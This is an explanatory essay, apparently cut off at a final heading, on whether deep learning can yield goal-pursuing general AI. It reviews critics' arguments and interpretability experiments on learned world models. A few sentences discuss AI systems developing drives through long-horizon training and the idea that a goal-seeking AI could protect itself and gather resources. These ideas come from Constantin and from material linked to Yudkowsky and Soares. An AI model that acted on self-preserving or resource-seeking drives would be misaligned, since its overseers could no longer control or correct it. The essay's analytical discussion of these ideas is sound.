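# Why deep learning may not produce a mind that acts on the world, and what that means for forecasts of general AI

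## What do deep learning, general intelligence and agency mean here?

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs by training them on examples instead of writing out instructions. Engineers set up a large network of simple calculating units, run examples through it, and adjust it step by step to reduce its measured errors. Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, were built this way. Some researchers expect larger networks and better training to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. Others hold that deep learning fits patterns in data, and that a mind which pursues goals in the world needs something more, which nobody yet knows how to build. If they are right, AGI may be much further off than recent progress suggests.

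### Training a network

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the answer on. The network stores what it learns in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a network that processes images, where early layers may come to detect edges and later layers faces. These features emerge as the weights are adjusted, without an engineer programming them.

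That adjustment needs a measure of error, called the loss. In a language model, the network reads a stretch of existing text and gives every possible next word a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next in the text. It is zero if the network gave that word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

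Suppose a toy network is given "The robot put the cup on the" and has to predict the last word, which is "shelf". Its vocabulary has three words, and it has one weight for each, used as that word's score. The weights start at 1 for "shelf", 2 for "floor" and 0 for "moon". Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. "Shelf" gets a probability of about 0.245, so the loss is −ln(0.245), or 1.41.

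The gradient is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little. For this loss, it equals the probability minus 1 for the correct word and the probability itself for each wrong word. Gradient descent then multiplies each weight's gradient by a chosen step size, here 0.5, and subtracts the result from that weight.

| Word | Weight before | Probability before | Gradient | Weight after | Probability after |
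|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shelf (correct) | 1.00 | 24% | −0.76 | 1.38 | 39% |
| floor | 2.00 | 67% | +0.67 | 1.67 | 52% |
| moon | 0.00 | 9% | +0.09 | −0.05 | 9% |

The loss has fallen from 1.41 to 0.95. The toy network still gives "floor" the highest probability, and training on a later sentence in which the cup lands on the floor will move the weights back the other way. Over many such sentences, these adjustments balance out when the network's probabilities match how often each word follows in the text, and in this sense the learning is statistical.

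In a real network, a weight several layers back affects the loss through all the layers after it, so the training program works backwards from the loss and multiplies the rates of change along each path. Karpathy's *microgpt* is a complete miniature language model trained this way, written in 200 lines of code. It has 4,192 weights and learns from about 32,000 first names, one letter at a time. Over 1,000 steps its loss falls from about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, and it then generates plausible new names, such as "karia". Large models have hundreds of billions of weights and are trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but Karpathy stresses that the core algorithm is the same.

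Developers call this stage pretraining. It produces a network that continues documents, and further training on selected conversations takes it partway to being an assistant that answers questions. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring text more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 17 × 24 and two of them reach 408. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each score. Each successful attempt then has a weight of +0.75, which raises the probability of every token in it, and each failed attempt has a weight of −0.25, which lowers the probability of its tokens. This method requires a way to check the answer but no recorded solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026),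 a technical survey, credits this kind of training with producing models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek that go back over their steps and check their work without explicit instruction to do so.

Reinforcement learning matters to any claim that these systems only imitate their data, because its training signal comes from what the model's own output achieved, whereas in pretraining the correct answer is a word that somebody once wrote. Karpathy plays down the difference, writing that the model still trains on documents, which now consist of its own tokens. That describes the arithmetic fairly but leaves out where the information comes from, and a checker can reward a solution that appears nowhere in the recorded text.

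The last component is ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding. It sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout, so the system stores new information in the text or in files.

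### From one task to many

Deep learning was narrow when critics first called it that. A network that read handwritten digits could do nothing else, and a network that recognised speech needed its own data and training run. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) lists speech recognition, image recognition and translation among the field's successes. Even optimists were describing a collection of separate quick judgements. The paper quotes a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon.

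A language model of 2026 uses one set of weights for all its tasks. Predicting the next word is a narrow task, but the text covers law, cookery, chess and computer code, and a network predicts better if it has learned regularities in all of them than if it has learned only spelling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence up to December 2025, found that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts. It also describes their abilities as "jagged", citing failures to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

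So "narrow" no longer describes the range of tasks these systems do, though it may still describe how unevenly they do them. "Statistical" still describes how they are trained, but it is harder to say whether it also describes what training leaves in the weights. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argue that layered networks can hold higher-order patterns that work somewhat like categories or rules. They also think these networks still reason fairly shallowly about hypothetical cases.

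### Solving problems and pursuing goals

The Deep Dish, a blog whose author doubts that AGI is close, defines intelligence as the ability to solve a broad range of problems and uses two examples to distinguish it from agency. A pocket calculator instantly solves problems that few people could do in their heads, yet it does nothing until somebody presses a key, and it has no goals of its own. An amoeba can solve almost no problems, but it compares the chemicals around it with those it met a moment ago and moves towards food.

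An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal. The amoeba meets this definition only loosely, which is a reason to treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton divide agency into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding between them, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all of this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up has several of these capacities to a small degree. A digit-reading network takes no action beyond its classification, so it hardly counts as an agent. A narrow system can still be an agent. AlphaGo, which learned to choose winning moves in the board game Go, was a capable agent within that one game.

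A language model answering a single question resembles the calculator. When the same weights run in a tool loop with the goal of repairing a faulty program, the system picks actions, reads the results and adjusts what it does next. The Deep Dish denies that this is real agency, because a language model has nothing at stake and only reflects the goals of the people who built and prompted it. Chai and Railton use a less demanding standard. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination, but the car still has to form its own plans for getting there. The less demanding standard is more useful for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, because a system that competently pursues a goal someone gave it changes the world as much as if the goal were its own.

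People disagree about the definition of AGI in the same way. The Deep Dish says a true AGI must have desires of its own and be able to create new explanations. By that standard, a system could do every office job and still not be an AGI. If one forecaster defines AGI as a system that can do all those jobs and another requires it to have its own desires, their dates may be decades apart even if they agree on how the technology will develop.

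### A robot in an untidy room

Four more terms describe what an agent might need inside it. A household robot whose owner has asked it to keep the living room tidy can illustrate them.

The robot's camera produces a grid of coloured dots. The robot could describe the room using only those dots, or as cups, socks and shelves, or as rubbish and things that somebody still wants. Each of these is an ontology, a set of kinds of things that a system uses to describe the world. "Tidy" is easy to define in terms of cups or rubbish, but nearly impossible to define in terms of dots. Constantin (2017), in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, gives a test of whether a system has grasped a kind of object: replace its 64-by-64-pixel images with 128-by-128 ones, and check whether it still picks out the same things. The robot would pass if it still recognised the same cups after its owner fitted a sharper camera,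 even though every list of dots had changed. Ontology change happens when a system replaces one ontology with another, as when the robot has sorted everything on the floor into "mess" and then finds that some of it is a half-finished jigsaw.

A world model is an internal representation that lets the robot predict how the room will change, including in response to its own actions. For example, the robot could use it to predict that a cup will fall if pushed past the edge of the table, or that the children will come home at four.

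To choose an action, the robot needs preferences as well as predictions. Theorists represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Suppose three cups safely on the shelf are worth 10, three cups left on the table 4, and a broken cup −20. The robot's world model puts the chance of dropping a cup at 10% if it carries all three together and at 1% if it makes three trips. Carrying them together has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Making three trips has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7, and doing nothing has a utility of 4, so the robot makes three trips. It might choose differently if the utility function also took time into account.

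The 10% in that sum depends partly on the robot itself, including the strength of its grip and the steadiness of its arm. A system's self-model is its representation of its own knowledge, dispositions and situation, which it can use to make decisions. If a robot's self-model includes the fact that its camera sees clear glass poorly, the robot can slow down near the drinks cabinet. Without that information, it will keep breaking glasses until somebody retrains it. The robot is also one of the objects in the room, a condition researchers call embedded agency. Chai and Railton hold that neural networks can in principle acquire self-models, even if they remain far from full self-consciousness.

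An engineer could build this robot with a separate, labelled module for each of the four, but a trained network has no such labels. It may contain something that functions as a world model, spread over millions of weights, or it may rely on shortcuts that fail in an unfamiliar room. Researchers can find out which only by testing its behaviour and studying its internals.

### Explaining a mind and producing one

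The complaint that deep learning fails to explain minds sounds like the complaint that it cannot produce one, but the two need different evidence. Someone may know every step of the training procedure and still be unable to say how the finished network represents a cup, or whether it has a goal. Critics have a strong case on explanation, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

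The other complaint is that no amount of deep learning will produce a mind, meaning a system with the capacities that general intelligence needs. This is a prediction about what networks will do, and it does not follow from the first complaint, since evolution produced human beings without any theory. Nor does being able to explain something imply being able to make it, as astronomers' understanding of stars shows.

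A critic who moves from the first complaint to the second must also assume that a search without understanding will fail. Constantin defended this assumption in 2017. She argued that image-recognition networks worked because their designers already knew a good deal about how vision works and built that knowledge in, whereas nobody knew how concepts work. She compared hoping to get general intelligence by accident from very large networks to hoping to get a cure for cancer by accident from very large biological datasets.

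Language is one test of that premise. Chai and Railton recount that in the 1960s, many theorists thought only innate, rule-governed structures could explain how people produce and understand an endless variety of sentences. Large language models, trained from scratch on text, later produced more fluent language than hand-built rule systems ever had, although this didn't settle how people produce and understand language. The premise therefore doesn't hold in general, but it could still hold for a particular capacity, such as a stable goal or a usable self-model, if developing that capacity does too little to improve a network's performance in ordinary training.

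## What is the argument, and who has made it?

The argument that deep learning will not by itself produce general AI rarely appears whole in one place. Its main versions combine into five steps:

1. A system that pursues goals in the world needs certain capacities. It has to describe one thing in several ontologies, predict what its actions will cause, keep the content of its goal fixed while its picture of the world changes, and model itself as a part of that world.
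2. Present methods do not supply these capacities, and larger networks of the same kind will not supply them either.
3. Nobody knows how to build them.
4. General AI therefore has to wait for conceptual advances.
5. Forecasts that extrapolate from growing scale therefore give dates that are too early.

The two conclusions need more support than they usually get. If training produces the capacities without anyone designing them, it doesn't matter that nobody knows how to build them. A need for new ideas delays general AI only if those ideas come slowly, so a forecaster could accept the first four steps and still expect general AI soon.

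### Constantin's change of mind

Sarah Constantin defended this argument twice and then gave up much of it. In her February 2017 essay, quoted in the previous section, she relied mainly on step 3. She expected that if human-level AI arrived within about a hundred years, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough, not just from scaling up and adjusting existing algorithms.

She began with general statements such as "All men are mortal". Predicate logic can express them because it adds "for all" and "there exists" to "and", "or" and "not". Learning such statements from data is harder. A probability needs a defined set of cases, so somebody has to decide what counts as a man and how many men there are, and those definitions must still work when the raw data change. She held that nobody knew a general way to do this, and suspected that networks learned only clusters of similar data, whereas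 people have concepts. She then described a neural network as a restricted form of a Bayesian model, which holds probabilities and updates them as data arrive. She argued that if researchers cannot solve a problem with the general form, they cannot solve it with the restricted form.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "solve". A restricted class of models cannot represent anything that the wider class cannot. But her premise was that researchers had no method for the wider class, which does not rule out that training might find a solution. She partly allowed for this, noting that the restriction might make the problem easier.

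Her claim was also milder than it sounds, because she counted minor advances as breakthroughs. Her examples of major advances were neural networks themselves and backpropagation, the method of working backwards from the loss. The minor ones included new network designs, such as the convolutional networks used for images. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published later in 2017, was probably at least a minor breakthrough by that standard. Someone who expects new designs to keep coming at the rate of the past decade can agree with the whole essay and still forecast general AI soon. The essay contradicts only the view, which some people had defended to her, that no new ideas are needed, even minor ones.

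She published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. She granted that a machine with goals of its own would be hard to make safe, but was reassured because she thought such a machine was more than ten years away. This time she gave more weight to step 1, and argued that an agent needs an adequate world model, the ability to reason about causes, and goals that survive a change of ontology. It needs causal reasoning because choosing an action means comparing its consequences with those of the alternatives.

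Constantin illustrated the last of these with a chess engine. An engine trained on one format for recording the game generally cannot carry its knowledge over to another. A human player who wants to win has the same goal on a wooden board, on a screen or in a newspaper column. She concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals coherently over time. She also gave a reason to expect the missing ideas to come slowly: the field rewarded engineers for incremental progress and left the deeper questions to a few independent dreamers.

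Constantin's third text, *Rethinking AI*, reversed her earlier main conclusion. She no longer believed that machine learning was off track, and she now thought the way to bet was that the industry would sooner or later create minds as fully intelligent as human ones. In the post, she mentions that she is about to attend LessOnline and Manifest, two gatherings in Berkeley. LessOnline was due to open on May 31, according to the announcement *Come to Manifest 2024 (June 7-9 in Berkeley)*, so she wrote the post around the end of May or the first week of June 2024.

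She kept two different kinds of doubt. One is that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She was willing to bet that no drug would enter clinical trials without some kind of laboratory test first, however good protein-structure prediction software became. She also denied that a language model trained only on digital data would invent molecular nanotechnology. These limits on what can be discovered by reading apply to human chemists as much as to machines. They may slow down what a general AI achieves, but they are no reason to think that nobody will build one.

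Her other doubt is directly relevant to the argument. She still thought there was something special about seeking goals, a quality that people and other mammals clearly have, though she did not claim to understand it. It might include awareness of one's own existence. She thought an AI without this quality could not robustly protect itself or gather resources, and she did not see it in any 2024 model.

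Constantin gave up the forecast in step 5 mainly because she had misjudged the industry, including how readily investors would pay for unusual approaches. She cites no experiment in which a network kept a goal through a change of ontology or formed a usable self-model, and she still holds, at least for agency, the claim in step 2 that existing systems lack something. She can consistently hold that claim without the forecast, because a capacity that is missing now could still be developed soon.

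### Jaeger's case against algorithms

Constantin never held that general AI was impossible, and in 2017 she explicitly denied that it was. Johannes Jaeger comes much closer to that view in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). Jaeger, who works in the philosophy department of the University of Vienna and argues from biology, calls general AI within the present algorithmic framework "extremely unlikely". He predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory.

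He takes general intelligence to include reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity, and forming new representations of what one knows. He holds that formal methods can capture only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. He attributes this limit to three differences between organisms and programs.

The most basic difference between a living cell and a program is that the cell makes itself. Its metabolism produces proteins and the fats that form its membrane. The proteins fold into working shapes only under the conditions inside the cell, which the membrane maintains by controlling what passes through. Each process depends on the others, and when they stop the cell dies. Jaeger argues that goals come from this self-production. In this view, nobody gave a cell its goal of staying alive, whereas a program's goals always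 trace back to a programmer or a user.

The next difference concerns bodies. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, and a user can delete a program and reload it without affecting how it works. A cell has no such division, because its genes code for the enzymes that copy and read those genes. He thinks putting a program into a robot does not remove the division, because people still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program.

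He also distinguishes small worlds from large ones. In a small world, every problem has a defined starting point, target and set of possible steps. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what matters before they can solve anything. He argues that working out what matters cannot itself be a search problem, because defining the search would already require knowing what is relevant.

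Jaeger therefore relies almost entirely on steps 1 and 2, and treats the lack as fundamental, so that greater scale cannot fix it. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production, and that researchers have known this for decades. But he cites mathematical arguments that any such simulation of a living system must be incomplete, and adds that the language models of his day were not attempts at one.

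Much of the case depends on how he defines his terms. A bacterium meets all his conditions for agency but has hardly any intelligence, so making oneself is not sufficient for general intelligence. It is necessary under his definition of general intelligence, which requires goals that arise from within. If general intelligence meant only the ability to do the full range of human cognitive work, he would need a separate argument that a system whose goals come from outside could not do some of that work.

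Jaeger does make claims about performance, and later systems cast some doubt on them. He writes that algorithms cannot compete with people on ill-defined problems. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading systems writing software from simple prompts. Such prompts leave much of the problem for the system to define. Jaeger could call this good mimicry, a category he allows for, but that would not change a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

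Jaeger's treatment of relevance has a further difficulty. He says that even a bacterium can deal with the problem, because evolution has equipped it to tell food from poison. That equipment is a fairly simple chemical mechanism, which persisted because bacteria with worse mechanisms left fewer descendants. Training a network also preserves whatever lowers its error, and it is not obvious why evolution can produce a sense of relevance and training cannot. Jaeger answers that food matters to the bacterium, which can die, while nothing matters to the program. Even if he is right, a program with nothing at stake might still pick out the features of a situation that matter to its user.

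### Other components, or more time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, makes a more moderate claim. In his 2018 appraisal of deep learning, he argued that researchers will have to combine it with other techniques to reach general AI, with a large role for systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. He therefore relies on step 2 but only partly on step 3, because he proposes what to add.

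Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a narrower argument. "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence" (Alliancy, September 2026) reports that he considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He doesn't think predicting text is enough, but he expects trained networks to be a large part of the answer, so the common description of him as a critic of deep learning is mistaken. The design he proposed in 2022 has a world model at its centre, with other modules for perception, memory, evaluating outcomes and choosing actions, and he intended gradients to pass between the modules.

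Maud van Lier, then at the University of Innsbruck, applied the same approach to agency in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024). The paper defines an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on the history it can access, a repertoire of behaviour it can adapt, and its surroundings. By this definition, the language models of the time were not yet agents. Van Lier proposes combining two existing designs. One gives a language model a stored record of its experiences and has it reflect on them and plan. The other, Coscientist, connects a language model to tools for planning and running chemistry experiments. Van Lier therefore accepts step 2 for a language model on its own but offers a possible way round step 3, while acknowledging obstacles to building such a system.

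The claim that deep learning needs other components is hard to assess without knowing what counts as a component. Developers have already added reinforcement learning, tools and stored notes to the network that predicts the next word. If those count, the claim may be true but gives no reason to expect delay, because the additions are under way. If only a module of explicit logical rules counts, the claim is much bolder, and a system that reached general AI without one would refute it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Thane Ruthenis avoid some of this vagueness by focusing on the ability to form new concepts, which they think present systems lack.

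In the mildest version of the argument, present methods, perhaps with modest extensions, can produce the missing capacities, but doing so will take longer than the trends suggest. Constantin's position in 2024 is close to this, although she gave no dates, and so is Chai and Railton's view of self-models. A single network that kept a goal through a change of ontology would be strong evidence against a claim of impossibility, but little evidence against a delay, because the delay depends on how fast such abilities improve and how reliably they work outside the laboratory.

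### Evolution built minds without a theory

Step 3 supports a forecast of delay only if people rarely build what they do not understand. Constantin took her evidence for this from biology, noting that larger drug-screening programmes have not necessarily led to more successful drugs. Part of the problem is false positives. If a laboratory tests 10,000 useless compounds and its test wrongly passes 5% of them, it gets 500 candidates that do nothing. More computing power does not help if it produces more false leads of this kind.

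Biology also contains the best-known counterexample, since natural selection produced animals with concepts, goals and selves without using a theory of any of them. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why the goals were no accident. Prehistoric people who actively pursued a hot meal, a sharper axe or a popular friend did better than people who sat looking at the water, so selection favoured drives, though the particular way human drives feel may have been a fluke.

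*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* applies similar reasoning to machines. The more an AI system's success depends on making long plans and revising them when something unexpected happens, the more consistently it will steer towards particular results, if it works at all. "Wanting" here describes behaviour and implies no feeling. People show the same pattern when they find new ways to eat after hunting their usual prey to extinction.

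Evolution therefore refutes the general rule that a search without understanding cannot produce a mind. It does not show that training a network will succeed, because evolution searched for far longer and in a different way. For more than three billion years, selection has tested organisms by whether they survived and reproduced in the physical world. Jaeger thinks that brains arose to coordinate an animal's senses and movements in a large and complex world, and that calculation is only a tiny part of what they do. An animal that badly misjudged its own strength or speed was likely to die as a result. A network that predicts text faces no comparable test. Evolution on Earth also provides little evidence of how often blind search produces a mind, because only a planet where minds evolved has anyone to cite the example.

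Training has advantages over evolution that make the difference in time less decisive. An animal's early death carries very little information about which of its genes was at fault, and may just have been bad luck, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction of improvement for every weight at every step. Networks also start with a vast written record left by existing minds, which evolution never had. Developers can choose the conditions of the search, so if a capacity fails to appear, they can set tasks that require it. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh these advantages against three billion years of evolution, so the comparison can't be used to predict when general AI will arrive.

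The difference in what each process rewards is harder to set aside, and it shows where the comparison with drug screening applies. Screening fails when success in a dish is a poor guide to success in a patient. Next-word prediction avoids this problem when the aim is fluent language, because the training measure is very close to the ability developers want. It is much harder to measure whether a system will keep a goal for years as its beliefs change, and developers who reward something easier to measure may get a system that only passes the test. Training on long tasks with real obstacles narrows this gap, because a system that loses track of its goal halfway through will usually fail. But such tasks do less to develop abilities that a system doesn't need to complete them, such as accurately predicting how its own goals might change.

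## Can a trained network describe the same thing in more than one way?

To describe one thing in several ontologies, a system has to recognise it after the description has changed. In 2017, Constantin doubted that neural networks could do this because she thought they learned only percepts, not concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that are similar on some measure, while a concept is a kind of object that a system can still identify when the raw data change. She admitted, however, that she no longer knew what concepts were.

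### A cluster of pictures

A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 brightness values. A program can measure the distance between two such pictures by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. It could then define "man" as any picture within a distance of 10 from a standard stick figure, and that definition would be a percept.

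Suppose the camera's owner upgrades to 128 by 128 pixels. Each new picture has 16,384 values, so the program cannot subtract it from a list of 4,096, and the definition no longer identifies anything. A programmer could enlarge the old pictures by copying each pixel into a block of four. Every squared difference would then occur four times, which doubles the distance, so the cutoff would have to rise from 10 to 20. This repair depends on the programmer knowing how the two formats are related, and it would not help if the next batch of data consisted of voices or names. The definition was poor even before the upgrade, because thousands of values change when the same man turns sideways.

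The same problem affects Constantin's example of a general statement, "All men are mortal". Suppose a system starts by treating every possible rate of mortality as equally likely, then observes 999 men, all mortal. The chance that the next man is mortal is then 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. But the chance that the next N men are all mortal is 1,000/(1,000 + N), which is 50% for another 1,000 men and about one in eight million for 8 billion.

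So the probability of the general statement depends on how many men there are, and on whether two photographs show two men or the same man twice. A system could do better by giving a law without exceptions some weight from the start, but it would still need the concept "man" to state that law. A database avoids this problem because somebody has already listed the objects in it. Constantin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the harder case, in which a system has to infer from unlabelled data which objects exist.

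### Joining two networks

The chess engine in Constantin's 2023 essay works with only one game format, which is the same weakness the stick-figure definition has. Commenters replied that this is easy to fix, because a vision network can read the position from a photograph of the board and pass it to the engine in the engine's notation. They added that translation systems can work between two languages even if their training data contain no direct translations from one to the other.

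Another commenter objected that the chess example involves two networks and some connecting code, and that the engine itself still cannot read an image. This hardly matters for forecasts of what AI systems will do, because the combined system plays chess from photographs, but it weakens the example as evidence about Constantin's claim about learning, because a person supplied the conversion. The translation example is harder to dismiss when a single network translates, since nobody has written a converter for that pair of languages. A fair way to test her claim is therefore to look inside one network and check whether different inputs lead to the same internal description.

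### Many routes to one place

Board games offer a simple version of that test, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained only to predict a legal next move from lists of moves such as "A4". It was never shown a board or given the rules, and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

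The researchers looked for the board using probes, which are small separate models trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover what was on each square, and editing the internal board changed the moves the network predicted. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the same network's board was easier to read when the probes classed each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Training had produced a description that was not in the input and differed from the one the first researchers had looked for.

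But a network can make legal moves without such a description. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high. A program that ignores the board and chooses a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore propose a stricter test, in which a network should accept the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state.

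Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter test to networks trained on taxi rides through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. The predicted turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, but the networks did poorly on the stricter test. A map reconstructed from their routes had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that do not exist. Their route planning also broke down when the researchers forced detours. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

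Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of one of these networks, which had learned from random walks through the city, and came to the different conclusion that it held a good map and used it. They found an internal pattern for each intersection. When they inserted one of these patterns and fed in a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets they tested, and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to put the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn reached the destination in at least one trial.

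The network made mistakes because its patterns for different intersections overlap. It packs the 4,516 patterns mostly into 244 dimensions, which allow at most 244 directions at right angles to one another. The average angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is about 48 degrees, so activating one pattern also activates its neighbour at about two-thirds strength. The true position still stands out clearly on familiar rides. But the test rides were longer, with a median of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9 in training. On long, unfamiliar rides, the signal for the true position could weaken until the signal for a wrong intersection was stronger. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the problem.

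Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, the network's internal activity placed both routes at the correct intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test of shared continuations. The network had identified one place from two descriptions, and the errors arose later in the ride. This weakens the case for inferring a bad map from bad routes, at least for this network. The network was still an unreliable driver, making an illegal move on 8.5% of the longer rides and on 25.6% of those with forced detours.

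### From ellipses to forces

Two routes to a street corner are different descriptions within a single ontology, but in astronomy the ontology itself has changed. Johannes Kepler described a planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton described the same motion using a force proportional to the product of the sun's and planet's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Both descriptions predict where the planet will be, but Newton's also applies to problems unrelated to orbits.

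Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would make the same step. They trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small sample of true forces to see whether it could predict the rest. If it already represented the masses, distances and velocities, a few examples should have been enough.

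The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers gave its predictions for five samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance. When the program used predictions from a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law all five times.

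A light planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so one could object that no network could work out that mass from positions alone. The researchers partly addressed this objection by including two true force values from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies whose masses came from the same range, and again did not recover Newton's law.

Their results for Othello are more mixed than their overall conclusion suggests. They labelled boards 0 or 1 at random, gave a network 100 examples, and checked whether it treated different move sequences alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708, so training on the game had not helped. But when the task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and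 the untrained one 75.4%. Training on Othello had left useful information about the board in the network, even though the network did not treat the whole board as its basic unit when it learned a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to the data format. The 2025 network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting code, so neighbouring bins began training no more related than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network had only a rough internal map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. A network cannot apply an inverse-square law without a usable representation of distance. This resembles Constantin's worry about pixels, because the raw format hid a relation that the concept depends on.

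Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the network received, and measured how well simple probes could recover the shape of the ellipse and the force from the network's internal activity. A score of 1 means the probe recovers the quantity exactly.

| Past positions visible | Score for ellipse | Score for force |
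|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The same kind of network thus learned mainly Kepler's description or mainly Newton's, depending on how many past positions it was given. This problem was simpler than the original, with one planet, a sun of fixed mass and a single time step. Being able to read a force from the network is also weaker evidence than showing that the network can use that force in a new task. Still, the experiment refutes the idea that a general-purpose network can form only the curve-fitting description. The researchers determined which description the network learned by setting the number of past positions it received.

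### Agreement across pictures, words and languages

Large networks trained on ordinary photographs and text provide a broader test, because they process the same things in very different formats. Suppose researchers have 1,000 photographs with captions. For a photograph of a man on a beach, they list the ten other photographs that a vision network places closest to it. For its caption, they list the ten other captions that a language network places closest. If four of those captions belong to the listed photographs, the overlap is 40%, compared with about 1% by chance. This measure compares relations between things, so it works even though one network processes pixels and the other processes words.

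*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that as vision and language networks grow, the distances they assign between items become more alike. It proposed that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers disagree about how much the similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging on. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) challenged the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, according to this challenge, some of the apparent agreement may arise because networks have a growing number of ways to match by accident.

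*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. On a standard similarity score, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so a high score alone doesn't show that training has made networks alike. The lower score for trained models doesn't rule out that they learned some of the same things, because untrained networks may look alike simply by passing on the structure of the same text. It is more telling that the trained models were most alike while processing the input and differed more in the steps that led to an answer, and that their similarity was strongest on problems where their reasoning failed.

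Similarity between two networks also doesn't show whether either can move between formats. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines a single network, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal features were active in all three languages, including ones for smallness and for opposites. Other features indicated which language to answer in. This comes close to what Constantin asked for, since the raw data change completely and nobody wrote a converter.

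### Knowing when to change the description

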